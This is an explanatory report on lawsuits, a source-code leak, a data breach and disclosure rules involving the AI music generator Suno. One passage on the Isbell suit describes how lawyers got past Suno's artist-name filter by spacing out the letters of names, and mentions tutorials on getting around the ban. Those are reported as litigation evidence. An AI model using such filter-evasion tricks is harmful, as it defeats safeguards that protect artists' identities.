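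Copyright experts disagree about whether a model can store a song. According to Pinsent Masons, critics say a model keeps only scattered statistical information and assembles an output from it when prompted. But if a short prompt reproduces the melody of "Daddy Cool", the model must contain enough information to rebuild it. It is harder to say whether the law should call that a copy, and German appeal judges may have to decide. GEMA won a similar case over song lyrics against OpenAI in November 2025, and OpenAI has appealed.

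A German court applied American copyright law to Suno's training of its models, even though the training took place in the United States. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* points to a German rule that lets a collecting society bring claims from several countries against one infringer in a single court. Reed Smith adds that only collecting societies can use this route, so it wouldn't help Universal or Sony.

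The court rejected fair use, as early reports had said. On the day of the ruling, Copyhype (2026) had only accounts from people who had heard it, because the full text was not yet public. Two weeks later, SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) examined the 137 pages of written reasons and confirmed that the court had decided the point under US law. According to Simmons & Simmons, the court weighed all four fair-use factors in favour of the composers and distinguished the case from the 2025 rulings for Anthropic and Meta. The similarity between the outputs and the original songs mattered here because a close imitation can compete with the original.

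According to CMS, the Munich court also found that Suno had obtained the works by stream ripping. American judges had only found that allegation plausible, and the Munich finding doesn't settle whether YouTube's cipher is an access control.

Suno must stop copying the six songs for training in the United States, stop storing them in its model and stop offering that model in Germany. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports the orders, which carry penalties of up to €250,000 for each breach. Suno must also disclose what it earned from the infringement and pay damages, with the amount still to be set. Since Suno announced in August that it would retire its older models, the ban on offering them in Germany may cost it less than the damages.

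GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, said that "AI models built on stolen intellectual property have no protection under the law". GEMA wants Suno to license its whole repertoire, although the orders cover only six songs. If the ruling stands, GEMA could presumably bring the same case over many other songs, which gives Suno a good reason to negotiate.

Suno said the ruling rested on a "fundamental mischaracterization" of its technology, its use and US law. It was considering an appeal, according to Green's *Humans 1, AI 0* (2026). The judgment was not final when CMS described it, and it is unclear whether Suno has since appealed.

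American judges don't have to follow the Munich court, and the labels would have trouble reusing its reasoning on market harm. That reasoning depended partly on songs that Suno generated, but Universal and Sony say they aren't currently claiming that Suno's outputs infringe. Tony Justice and other independent musicians do make that claim in their case against Suno. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) reports that the court let it proceed in August, even though the musicians had not identified outputs that closely resembled their own songs. They had instead given 100 examples of Suno closely imitating other existing songs or including details that identify an artist.

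### Jason Isbell's suit

Isbell, a six-time Grammy winner, sued in Boston federal court with Lowery, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle. They want to represent other musicians in a class action. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action* points out that the case contains no copyright claim. Most of the 17 counts concern the right of publicity, which under state law lets people control the commercial use of their name, voice and likeness.

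This right could cover imitations of a singer's voice, which the labels' copyrights do not. It normally stays with the performer, who often doesn't own the copyright in the recording. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, so Suno would need other arguments against claims based on this right. Suno might argue that federal copyright law overrides these state claims, as a court ruled in X's case against Bright Data.

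In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), the four musicians rely on a 1992 decision about the game-show presenter Vanna White. Samsung had run an advertisement showing a robot in a wig, dress and jewellery beside a board like the one on "Wheel of Fortune". Nobody would have mistaken the robot for White, but an appeals court held that Samsung could still have exploited her identity. Isbell and the others argue that Suno goes further, because it also responds to a musician's name.

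Their lawyers tested this by entering only names. "Jason Isbell" produced an Americana song. "Lonnie Rashid Lynn", the legal name of the rapper Common, produced reflective hip-hop with soul samples, a style that would be hard to guess from the name. Suno blocked some famous names, but putting a space between each letter got past the filter. Michael Jackson's name, spaced this way, produced two songs called "Glovebox Moonwalk", with a picture of a white glove.

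The lawyers also used "The Chicks" to generate a country song, saved the voice from it, and had that voice sing jingles for Ford and Popeyes. This gives musicians who sell endorsements a reason to worry.

#### What the tests show about training

The tests show that some part of Suno's system recognises the names. It is less certain that the music model learned them from labelled recordings, as the musicians allege. Suno also writes lyrics, titles and descriptions, and a language model trained on ordinary text would associate Jackson with his glove. That model could turn his name into "1980s pop-funk" and pass only that description to the model that makes the audio. In that case Suno could leave artist names out of its training metadata, as it says it does, and still produce music that suits a named artist.

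When Suno's filter detects an artist's name, it displays the message "we don't reference artists directly" and suggests similar styles. For Taylor Swift, it suggested pop, country, country pop and synth-pop.

The voices would be better evidence. The musicians say that Suno's version 5.5 imitated Tom Waits's gravelly singing and the tone and phrasing of the blues guitarist Buddy Guy. A test could compare many songs generated from Waits's name and a style description with many generated from the same description alone. If listeners consistently heard Waits only in the first group, it would be hard to attribute the resemblance to the description.

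The musicians may not need to prove how the names got into Suno's system, because they argue that Suno uses a name commercially whenever its product responds to it, even if the result doesn't sound much like the artist. That would be a broad reading of publicity law, since search engines and streaming services also respond to names. The musicians reply that those services use a name to lead people to the artist's own work, while Suno uses it to make a substitute.

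In other counts, the musicians accuse Suno of collecting voiceprints without consent, in breach of an Illinois law on biometric data. They say Suno measured pitch, breath and other features of individual singers' voices. They define a voiceprint as something that can identify a person, so Suno could reply that it used such measurements to generate music, not to recognise anyone. Independent musicians led by David Woulard had already brought voiceprint and publicity claims against Suno in October 2025, so the idea did not come from the leak.

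#### How the suit uses the leak

Isbell and the other musicians cite 404 Media's report in their account of how Suno gathered music. The report supports their claim that Suno scraped recordings on a huge scale, but not their more important claim that Suno paired them with performers' names, because the published code doesn't show what metadata Suno kept. The musicians make that second claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for allegations they expect to prove later.

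Suno's reply to the leak may have been more useful to them. They quote its claim that filters block artists' names, then describe tests that they say disprove it. These tests used Suno versions 4.5, 5 and 5.5, the last released in March 2026, while the labels' tests dated from before June 2024.

The musicians also accuse Suno of undermining its own ban on artists' names. They found YouTube tutorials by people who earn commission for bringing Suno new subscribers. One explains how to "get around" the ban, and another demonstrates a voice modelled on Justin Bieber's.

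A Suno spokesperson said the company exists to help people make original music, "not to trade on anyone's name". Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026) reports that Suno also stood by its protections, including blocking names. The part of the response that the site quotes does not address the trick with spaces.

### The Presley and Eminem cases

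On November 6, a group of music publishers and companies that control Elvis Presley's image sued Suno in California. Eight Mile Style, which controls the publishing rights to hundreds of Eminem's songs, filed a separate suit the same day. Eminem is not a plaintiff, according to The Express Tribune's *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue AI music generator Suno* (2026).

Both cases concern compositions, meaning the melody and words of a song, while the labels are suing over recordings. This gives the publishers an advantage in challenging Suno's output, because an imitation that does not infringe the label's copyright can still infringe the publisher's if it copies the tune or the lyrics. Eight Mile Style says that Suno reproduced parts of Eminem's lyrics, and gives examples.

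*Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT-6, is the most detailed account of the two complaints. By its count, the Presley suit covers 859 compositions, including other artists' songs, such as Chubby Checker's "Let's Twist Again", and the Eminem suit covers 269. Both sets of plaintiffs also accuse Suno of bypassing technical protections and removing information about who owns the rights.

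Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that the plaintiffs want hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages. The maximum of $150,000 a song would come to about $169 million for the 1,128 compositions, so the plaintiffs must be counting on further damages for the other violations and on a jury that awards close to the maximum.

Only the Presley suit includes identity claims. Henderson (2026), in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*, reports that the estate accuses Suno of unlawfully using Presley's name, image and likeness. The estate relies partly on Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which covers simulated voices as well as real ones. The act also covers technology whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness. Suno can argue that imitating Presley is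 not the primary purpose of software that makes 7 million songs a day. The estate's other claims, over the use of Presley's identity and the distribution of imitations, don't depend on the software's primary purpose.

It is unclear whether either complaint cites the July leak. Hetzscholdt lists "alleged leaked source code" among the evidence that plaintiffs in AI cases increasingly use, but does not say what it contributed to these two complaints. The Presley group had recently sued Anthropic over 274 songs, and Eight Mile Style was already suing Meta, so both may well have sued Suno without the leak.

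Suno did not immediately comment on the new suits. Its usual fair-use defence would not answer the claims about Presley's voice.

### Who agreed to the licences, and who gets paid?

Some artists were also unhappy with the labels. Thirty-one organisations representing artists, songwriters and managers published an open letter on June 22 about the deals that record companies and music publishers were making with Suno and other AI companies. They asked for consent, fair pay and openness about the terms, according to AI Musicpreneur. The European Music Managers Alliance coordinated the letter, and the signatories included the Ivors Academy and the Featured Artists Coalition.

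About two weeks earlier, the American Federation of Musicians had filed its suit against Universal and Warner over unpaid AI licensing. IFPI, the international labels' organisation, responded to the June letter by defending its members. A spokesperson said they had sued infringers and developed new licences to protect artists and songwriters, according to AXS TV.

Musicians can't easily check whether they are getting a fair share, because the financial terms of the deals are mostly secret. A featured singer's contract may entitle them to part of the licensing income, but a session player who was paid a single fee may have no such clause. If a label wins or settles a case against Suno, it may not pass on much of the money to either of them.

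Isbell's suit could change this. He and the other plaintiffs argue that a label can license a recording but needs the performer's consent to license the performer's identity. They point out that Warner and BMG promised their artists a choice about some uses. If the argument succeeds, Suno would need permission from performers as well as labels, giving performers more bargaining power. It would also make licensing millions of older recordings much harder, since many of the performers are dead or difficult to find.

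### Musicians who use or defend Suno

Some musicians think training AI on existing music is no different from learning to play. In July 2025, a year before the leak, independent artists, technologists and others published *Open Letter in Support of Responsible AI Music Innovation* (2025) in response to lawsuits and an earlier open letter. Their letter compares AI training to a child learning guitar by listening to the Beatles. Shulman has made a similar comparison.

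Isbell and his co-plaintiffs reject the comparison between AI training and a young guitarist's learning because of the scale. A young guitarist hears one song at a time, usually with no commercial purpose, and could never hear more than a tiny fraction of the music online. Scale matters for the effect on other musicians, but it doesn't by itself show that the training is copying rather than learning. The Munich ruling challenges the comparison more directly. A child who has learned "Mambo No. 5" can usually play it at home without a licence, but can't sell recordings of it without one.

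Other users judge the tool separately from how Suno got its data. Jack Righteous, who publishes guides to Suno, wrote in *Suno’s Dismissal Bid in a Much Bigger AI Music Fight* that any unlawful scraping should come to light and that breaking the anti-circumvention rules "matters". But he objected to what he thought the independent musicians' case implied about AI-assisted music in general.

In a comment under the February letter on The Trichordist, a punk songwriter described uploading ten rough acoustic demos to Suno and receiving what sounded like a finished album by a full band. The songwriter loved it and still listened to it often, but later noticed the same voice, drum sounds and chord choices in other people's Suno songs. On another occasion, the songwriter used Suno to arrange a demo, then recorded a new version using some ideas from Suno's arrangement.

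The songwriter claims credit for writing the songs but not for performing them. They see plenty of bad uses for Suno, such as stealing songs or selling ones made from a prompt. They planned next to form a real band, learn the album and record it live.

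## What did commentators and the public make of the leak?

Commentators argued over whether the leak contained anything new, and whether Suno had stolen music or learned from it as a musician would. Most were journalists or people commenting online, and all of them relied on 404 Media's article because the outlet published only excerpts of the code. The many later reports therefore don't independently confirm it. AInauten's *Hackers Expose How AI Music App Suno Stole Decades Worth of Copyrighted* repeated the technology site Futurism's verdict that "the evidence is damning", but also warned that the case relied on one outlet and that "verification matters more than outrage".

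### Was it news?

In TechRadar's *Suno trained its AI on millions of songs from YouTube Music*, David Nield reported that most online commenters were unsurprised. One wrote on Reddit that "this is literally what every LLM in existence has done". (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots.) In a Slashdot discussion of 404 Media's article, one reader compared the shock to licking a dead battery. SyncSummit's *So, what’s this about Suno getting hacked?*, written for people who license music to film and television, called Suno's unlicensed training "a known known for years".

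Journalists who considered the leak newsworthy usually cited the detail it revealed. 404 Media called it "a rare look at exactly how AI models and tools are built". The Verge's *Suno snatched millions of songs from YouTube, Genius, and Deezer* gave a more specific reason, that Suno had avoided revealing what its datasets contained and how it had acquired them. The Next Web's *A hack just showed how Suno’s AI music was really built* said that "none of this is entirely new" but that the leak showed "the machinery" behind what Suno had already admitted in general terms.

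| Question | Public before July 15, 2026 | Added by the leak |
|---|---|---|
| How much music did Suno use? | Tens of millions of recordings, by its own account | Hours of audio for nine datasets, and a clip count for one |
| Did it take music from YouTube? | The labels' accusation, and datasets that music publishers gave to Billboard | Suno's own code, with YouTube names on two datasets |
| Which other sites did it use? | Jamendo, according to Jamendo's lawsuit | Deezer, Pond5, Genius, Freesound, MuseScore, the score library and podcasts |
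| How did it collect the music? | Stream ripping, according to the labels | Bright Data's proxies, searches for a cappella versions, a filter for non-music |
| Which songs did it take? | Over 61,000 recordings that the labels said they had matched | No songs in the published excerpts |
| Which models did it train on them? | Unknown | Still unknown |

The commenters who were unsurprised by the leak were right about the main point, because Suno had already admitted in August 2024 that it trained on copyrighted music without permission. 404 Media had called even that admission "not surprising".

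Suno had already told the labels privately about its YouTube downloads, but the press seems to have learned of that disclosure only from Judge Saylor's order in August 2026. In July, the public had accusations and evidence from other people, and the leak added Suno's own code. Suno's formal admission came seven weeks later, so the public would soon have learned about the downloads even without the hacker.

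The leak did reveal something new about Deezer and Pond5. A composer who sold tracks through Pond5 might have read Suno's 2024 statement, with its assurance about "abiding by paywalls", and concluded that Suno hadn't taken tracks from Pond5. The leak would have been news to that composer, though it didn't show which tracks Suno had taken.

The general method was also already known. A month earlier, Alex Reisner's *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music* (2026) had described the datasets behind The Atlantic's search tool. Three of the four were lists of links to songs on YouTube or Spotify, which developers could download with automated tools. But Reisner wrote that the recordings in any particular model were "a closely guarded secret". The leak was unusual because it linked named sources to a named company.

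Some coverage overstated what the leak showed. The Next Web said the hacker had shown musicians "exactly how" Suno used their work, although 404 Media could not tell how Suno had scraped any site except YouTube. SyncSummit listed "2.5 million tracks" beside Pond5's name among the material Suno had scraped, but that figure is the size of Pond5's whole library and did not come from the leaked code.

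The details may also matter more than the unsurprised commenters thought. TechRadar described the remaining dispute as one about fair use, since Suno had already admitted taking the music. But Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) pointed out that how Suno took it could affect that dispute too.

### Theft or learning?

TechRadar took the phrase "staggering theft" in its headline from a single Reddit comment, though Nield also wrote of "data theft" in the article. In China, the Yangtse Evening Post's *SunoAI遭黑客入侵，“搬运”海量版权音乐证据遭曝光* (2026) quoted a commenter who thought it irrelevant that the music came from the internet and called the scraping an organised theft of millions of artists' work. Another joked that Suno's lawyers must have found the risk worthwhile because the AI world rewards thieves. A third, who claimed to be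 a musician, said they were starting to really hate AI.

The newspaper reported that many commenters were shocked and angry, while TechRadar found that most were not surprised. People can be both angry and unsurprised, but the two reporters probably also read different threads. Neither reporter counted comments, and people who comment on a story like this are unlikely to be typical of the public.

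Before the leak, Ed Newton-Rex, the composer behind the Statement on AI Training, had called unlicensed training "theft". The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI Music is Everywhere. Is it Legal?* contrasts this view with AI companies' argument that such training is fair use. Newton-Rex resigned from the AI company Stability AI in 2023 because it held that position.

"Theft" fits badly as a legal term. In 1985 the US Supreme Court overturned convictions for transporting stolen property in a case about bootleg Elvis Presley records. It reasoned that a copyright infringer, unlike a thief, doesn't take the work away from its owner. People who call Suno's scraping theft could accept this and say they mean, for example, the loss of a licence fee or of any say in how a company uses their music.

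SyncSummit objected mainly to the competition, telling musicians in its article that Suno was taking their music to build a tool that would compete with them for streams, licensing deals and listeners. It went through the fair-use factors one by one, marked Suno "Fail" on each, and concluded that the hack "only reinforces" the case against the company.

That is far too confident. SyncSummit said Suno failed the fair use test partly because it is commercial, but a judge found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use even though Anthropic is also a commercial company. The article also treated criticism, teaching and news reporting as the only normal fair uses, but the law lists them as examples. It didn't explain what the leak added to its argument. Its strongest point, that Suno's songs compete with the music Suno trained on, doesn't depend on whether a recording came from Deezer or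 YouTube.

The opposing argument is that Suno did what every musician does. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, wrote in 2024 that "learning is not infringing", a line MusicRadar quoted in its report on the hack. Some Slashdot readers agreed. One wrote that people's songs also come from everything they have ever heard, which makes them "no different than AI". Another reader replied that no person could hear millions of songs and then produce millions more on demand within weeks, and compared this to people being able to buy a knife but not a nuclear weapon, though both can kill.

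#### The copy in the middle

Suno had to save a copy of each recording before analysing it, and the two sides disagree about whether that copying was wrong. Those who call the scraping theft generally think that saving a copy without permission was wrong, whatever Suno did next. Those who call it learning think that a copy made only for analysis harms nobody, and that people should judge Suno by the songs it produces. Suno's fair-use defence relies on the second view.

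Suppose a researcher ripped two million songs from YouTube to study how pop harmony had changed since the 1960s, published some graphs and deleted the files. If unauthorised copying is wrong in itself, the researcher did wrong on the same scale as Suno. Many people who are angry at Suno would probably forgive the researcher, which suggests that they object more to the competing product than to the copying. But the comparison with a young guitarist leaves out the copying, because a guitarist can learn from a song by hearing it, while Suno's software needed a file.

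The leak doesn't settle this. It shows that Suno copied a great many recordings, which Suno had never denied. It also adds little to the argument about scale, because Suno had already admitted to copying "tens of millions" of recordings, more than the leaked datasets seem to contain.

The leak could matter more for the narrower question of whether Suno had legitimate access to the music. A former Suno subscriber on Slashdot argued that ordinary users of services like YouTube could listen to the libraries Suno "stole" whenever they liked. This is a reasonable description of YouTube, but not of Pond5 or Deezer, which charge for access. Someone could believe that training is a kind of learning and still expect Suno to pay for access to the music. The published code doesn't show whether Suno paid.

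Suno's own rules are awkward for its argument. On August 10, less than four weeks after the leak became public, Suno published new terms of service that forbid users to obtain songs except through its download feature. The terms give "recording or stream ripping" as examples of banned methods, Music Business Worldwide reported. Suno could reply that it may set conditions for its customers without conceding that breaking YouTube's conditions was unlawful, but it would still have to explain why YouTube shouldn't expect others to follow its conditions too.

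A few commenters had no sympathy for either side. One Slashdot reader pointed out that YouTube owed some of its early success to illegally uploaded copyrighted videos, so it could hardly complain now. A commenter in another online discussion worried that the lawsuits would help large AI companies whichever side won, because a company like Suno could pay a fine and carry on, while the cost of licences would keep out small developers and open-source projects. That worry about the lawsuits' effects is plausible, but it has no bearing on whether Suno wronged the people whose music it copied.

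### Suno's users

Some Slashdot commenters used Suno themselves, and the leak doesn't seem to have put them off. One subscriber was learning to produce music with free software and second-hand equipment, and used Suno for ideas and as a base for new tracks. They called version 5.5's output "absolutely impressive". Another commenter recommended Eurorack, a type of modular synthesiser, to anyone who wanted inspiration.

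The former subscriber had paid for a year and then let the subscription lapse, but didn't give the scraping as a reason. The subscriber most enjoyed writing lyrics, describing how they should sound, and getting back a realistic song with full backing, but found that the music became repetitive. Dozens of attempts at an Irish jig produced perhaps four or five really different arrangements, and the rest were small variations. The subscriber thought Suno suited advertising jingles, game music and rough ideas for musicians to build on, but didn't want it to replace musicians.

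Another commenter accepted the comparison with human learning but complained that Suno "blatantly" used Billie Eilish's voice. They then noted that tribute bands had imitated Mick Jagger and Robert Plant for years. The commenter didn't say whether Suno produced the resemblance without being asked, which would be more troubling than if a user had prompted for it.

Slashdot attracts programmers and other technical people, so its Suno users may be less concerned about scraping than most. People who make a living from music have more to lose by using Suno. SyncSummit advised its readers not to pitch AI-generated music for film or television, because studios and networks ban it.

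### Could anyone use the stolen code in court?

No copyright lawyer or legal scholar seems to have published a view on whether the stolen code could serve as evidence, or whether relying on it would be right. The headline of Music Business Worldwide's report suggested that the code might strengthen the labels' case, but the report didn't discuss how they could get it admitted.

The theft alone probably wouldn't keep the code out of an American court. The rule that excludes illegally obtained evidence exists mainly to restrain the police. In 1921 the Supreme Court let the government use papers that private individuals had stolen from a man's office, because officials had played no part in the theft. In civil cases, judges are more likely to ask whether the side offering the documents helped to take them. Nobody has suggested that the labels or musicians had anything to do with ellie.191. Suno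 could still argue that the code contains trade secrets, but a judge can deal with that by sealing the code.

Proving what the code is could be harder, because whoever offered it would need enough evidence for a jury to find that it came from Suno and that nobody had altered it. Suno's statement that the incident "primarily involved outdated source code" would help, but it doesn't authenticate any particular file. Rick (2026), in *Did Suno Scrape Millions of Songs?*, an online analysis whose writer gives no surname or legal credentials, points out that source code can include prototypes and abandoned functions. The existence of a script for downloading from a website doesn't prove that anyone ran it. The totals in the leaked files are better evidence that someone did, since Suno would have had little reason to log 12,287 hours of audio it had never collected.

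The simplest solution is to avoid using the stolen copy. Someone suing Suno can ask it under oath whether it downloaded music from Deezer, and demand the original files with their dated history of changes. The labels did this for YouTube, and their complaint cites Suno's written answers. Isbell and the other musicians cite press coverage in their *Class Action Complaint*, but they would need stronger evidence at trial.

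Whether it was ethical to publish the leaked material got even less attention. American law gives journalists considerable protection when they publish material that someone else obtained illegally. In 2001 the Supreme Court sided with a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because he hadn't taken part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue. There was a good case for publishing the Suno material, since the company had refused for two years to name its sources and musicians had few other ways to find out.

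SyncSummit showed little sympathy for Suno, joking that "the hacker got hacked". The joke equates the breach with how Suno decided to collect its music, but ellie.191 claimed to have used an employee's stolen login, and nothing in the published code shows Suno using one. The hacker also took the personal details of Suno's customers, who had no say in those decisions.

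## What did Suno have to tell its users and the public?

Those customers learned of the theft from the press, almost eight months after it happened. Suno had known of the breach since November 2025 and had decided not to notify them individually. Most US state laws probably allowed that, because they cover only certain kinds of stolen data, but European law is stricter. Suno had also avoided naming the sources of its training data. Since January 2026, California has required AI companies to publish a summary of their training data. Suno has posted one, but it names none of the websites in the leaked code.

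### How many people did the breach affect?

404 Media first reported the hacker's claim to have accessed the details of hundreds of thousands of customers. But Have I Been Pwned's *Suno* (2026), a breach record added on July 20, lists 55,282,226 accounts. The stolen data included phone numbers for people who had signed up with one, and tens of thousands of Stripe purchase records with names, postal addresses, amounts paid, and each card's type, expiry date and last four digits.

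Nobody has publicly explained the gap between the two counts. The hacker showed 404 Media a sample of the customer list, while Have I Been Pwned obtained a copy of the dataset and counted every distinct email address. The counts may also cover different people, because "customers" can mean people who pay. Suno has about 2 million paying subscribers, so most of the 55 million must have used it for free.

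The larger figure seems reliable. Have I Been Pwned marks the data as verified, and *Suno Confirms Breach That Reportedly Impacted 55.3 Million Users* (Varvaris, 2026) cites TechCrunch's report that a Suno spokesperson "did not dispute" the figure. If each address belonged to a different person, the hacker had the details of about half the people who have ever used Suno. About 24% of the addresses had appeared in earlier breaches, according to Teiss' *Suno data breach exposed personal information of more than 55 million users*, which leaves roughly 42 million that were new to Have I Been Pwned.

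The payment records affected far fewer people. Even 100,000 of them would cover only about 5% of Suno's current number of subscribers.

### Did Suno have to notify its users?

In a statement quoted by Teiss, Suno said it had decided that individual notices "were not warranted under applicable privacy laws" because of "the limited nature of the customer information believed to be involved".

All 50 US states have breach-notification laws, and each protects its own residents, so Suno had to consider many definitions of personal information. California's definition, which is typical, covers a person's name combined with something from a fixed list, such as a Social Security number, medical information, or a card number with any code needed to use it. It covers an email address only if the thief also got a password or security answer that would open an online account. Massachusetts, where Suno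 is based, covers card numbers even without a security code. The Maine Attorney General's reporting form likewise has a field for what the thief took "in combination with" a name or other identifier.

Most of the 55 million records fall outside these definitions. They contain email addresses or phone numbers, and Have I Been Pwned does not list passwords among the stolen data. The Stripe records come closer because they include names, but they show only the last four digits of card numbers. Ohio's law, for example, treats a card number shown that way as redacted. If Have I Been Pwned's list is complete, Suno was probably right about most states, though a state with a broader definition could be an exception.

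The size of the breach doesn't change this, since these definitions depend on the kind of data, not the number of people affected. But the size makes Suno's word "limited" hard to accept, unless Suno meant only the kind of data. It's also unclear from the words "believed to be involved" whether Suno knew in November how much the hacker had taken.

#### European users

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, covers any information about an identifiable person, which normally includes an email address. It applies to American companies that offer services to people in the EU. Suno seems to accept that it has duties there. ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies' policies, reports that Suno's privacy policy gives extra rights to residents of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

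Under the GDPR, a company must report a breach to a data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high. Suno would find it hard to argue that there was no risk, because someone with the Stripe records could send a customer a convincing fake invoice with the right amount and the last four digits of their card. Whether the risk was high is more debatable, especially for users who had only an email address exposed.

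Suno probably had to tell European authorities about the breach, but not necessarily every European user. Its public statement covers only notices to individuals, but it might have reported the breach to authorities privately, since they don't usually publish such reports. If Suno didn't know in November that the hacker had taken European users' data, the 72 hours it had to report the breach would have started later. The maximum fine for failing to report is €10 million or 2% of annual worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $300 million a year, the maximum would be €10 million.

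Suno is not known to have sent users any later notice, and no regulator is known to have opened an inquiry. A company that notifies more than 500 Californians under state law must send a sample of the notice to the state's Attorney General, who publishes it.

Even if no law required a notice, Suno could have cheaply emailed one to its users. It would have helped them a little. They had no stolen passwords to change, but they could have watched for messages that used their purchase details.

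### What do users want from Suno?

Two users, Frank Rugnetta and Alec Pilavian, have filed separate lawsuits in Massachusetts, each seeking to represent all US users affected by the breach. They accuse Suno of negligence, breach of an implied contract, breach of the duty of good faith and unjust enrichment, according to Complete Music Update's *Two class action lawsuits filed over Suno’s big data breach* (2026). The claims also concern how Suno protected the data, so they don't depend entirely on whether it had to send notices.

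Pilavian, who lives in Florida and sued on July 24, blames "cheap, ineffective security measures". Music Business Worldwide's *Five things to know about Suno's data breach* reports that he wants damages and at least ten years of credit monitoring for the people affected. Credit monitoring warns people when someone opens an account in their name, but a thief would normally need more than the stolen Suno data to do that. Fake emails are a more likely danger, and the monitoring might not help much against them.

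Suno's users may have trouble showing that the breach harmed them. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts let a lawsuit over a pharmacy's data breach continue, but the stolen records in that case included Social Security numbers, and someone had filed a false tax return in one patient's name. The Suno breach is not known to have exposed Social Security numbers or led to similar fraud.

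In response to Pilavian's suit, Suno said the stolen material was mainly old source code and "a limited amount of information associated with certain users". It also said it had hired an outside cybersecurity expert to audit its first findings. No results from that audit have turned up.

### What does California require AI companies to disclose?

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), or AB 2013, which was meant to help consumers, became law on September 28, 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024) argued that Californians had "no insight into which data are used to train which products" and so could not make informed choices.

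Since January 1, 2026, anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians has had to post a "high-level summary" of its training data. PlainStamp's *California AB 2013* lists 12 required categories, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, which can be a general range, and whether they contain copyrighted material. The developer must update the summary before each new release or substantial change. Tene writes in *California's AB 2013* that the law seems to use "data" broadly enough to include copyrighted works such as songs.

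Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure* covers its music and video models. Readers can compare it with the leaked code on several of the points that California requires Suno to disclose.

| Required information | Suno's filing | Leaked code, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Users, unnamed licensing partners and, for some features, public instrument samples | Nine named datasets, including YouTube Music, Deezer and Pond5 |
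| Size | Over 100 million music files | 381,813 hours of audio |
| Copyrighted material | Data that "may be subject to" protection | No information |
| Purchased or licensed data | Some licensed content | No information |
| Collection period | Since 2023, still continuing | Code from about 2023 and 2024 |

The filing and the code probably describe different models. The current filing is undated, but the sources it lists are close to those Suno gives for v6, so Suno probably rewrote it around the September launch. In July, Suno had told 404 Media that its "public filings and disclosures" described training on public music files from other companies' websites. The current music filing does not mention such files. Suno still uses almost the same words as its July statement in its separate filing for speech models, so the music filing may once have contained them too.

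As a result, a Californian who reads the music filing today would not learn that Suno had trained earlier models on recordings from YouTube. It is unclear whether AB 2013 requires a company to keep information about retired models online.

Suno may satisfy California's AB 2013 on sources, since the "high-level summary" the law requires could mean broad categories instead of names. But the law also requires developers to state whether the training data includes copyrighted material, and Suno's "may be" doesn't answer that, particularly now that Suno licenses music from Warner. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so California would probably have to enforce it through its general law on unfair business practices. The state is not known to have acted against Suno.

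#### What the filing suggests about v6

The filing provides more evidence about Universal and Sony's claim that Suno trained v6 on songs made by its older models. Suno lists users' "Content" separately from information about their activity, so "Content" must mean more than a record of which songs people preferred. Suno also compares the amount of data it has with "the number of outputs that have been generated" on its service, which would be strange unless generated songs were part of the training data. In the same filing, Suno says it uses synthetic data, meaning data made by software.

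The filing is better evidence than the press statements the labels have relied on, though it covers several models and does not name v6. It also makes "over 100 million" less informative than it looks, because at 7 million songs a day, Suno's users generate that many in about two weeks.

Suno tells users in its privacy policy about training on their data. ConductAtlas reports that Suno may train on users' prompts, music and voice recordings without asking for consent first, although people in the EU may have a right to object.

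### Would European rules reveal more?

The EU's AI Act requires a more detailed summary of training content, but probably not from Suno. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose AI models have had to fill in a standard template. They must list the top 10% of the domain names they scraped, ranked by the amount taken from each, though smaller companies may list fewer.

A general-purpose model can competently do many different tasks, as the language models behind chatbots can. As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ calculations and it can produce language, as text or audio, or make images or video from text. Suno hasn't published how much computing it used. Its software sings words, which might count as language, but a model that only makes songs does one fairly narrow task. No EU training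 summary from Suno has turned up.

If the requirement did apply, version 5.5, released in March 2026, would already have needed a summary. If Suno was still using the audio in the leaked datasets, the summary would almost certainly have listed YouTube. It might not have listed Deezer, because the nine datasets point to only eight sites, and 10% of eight is less than one. The list would be longer if Suno had also taken podcasts from thousands of separate domains, as the leaked code suggests it tried to do.

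### Did anyone call for stronger laws?

No proposal for stronger disclosure rules appears to cite the leak. The TRAIN Act, which US Senator Peter Welch of Vermont introduced in November 2024, would address the difficulty musicians had in finding their own songs in Suno's data. It would let copyright owners obtain a subpoena for the relevant records if they believed in good faith that a developer had trained AI on their work. If the developer refused to comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise.

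AB 2013 doesn't require Suno to identify individual songs. The TRAIN Act could help a composer who sells music through Pond5 find out whether Suno trained on a particular track, without first bringing a copyright suit. Congress is not known to have passed the act.

### The labelling plan

On July 10, five days before 404 Media's article, eight organisations proposed labels for AI music on streaming services. They were the record labels' trade bodies IFPI, RIAA, A2IM, WIN and IMPALA, along with the Recording Academy, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the Human Artistry Campaign. The proposed labels would show listeners how a recording was made, but not what the AI was trained on.

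Music Business Worldwide's *Suno, sued by major labels, says ‘transparency is important’* describes the two categories. "AI-Generated" would apply when AI made all or most of the creative elements, such as the lead vocal or a key instrumental part. "AI-Assisted" would apply when people performed the lead vocal and main instruments but used AI for some other elements. The system would be voluntary and would not cover lyrics, composition, videos or cover art.

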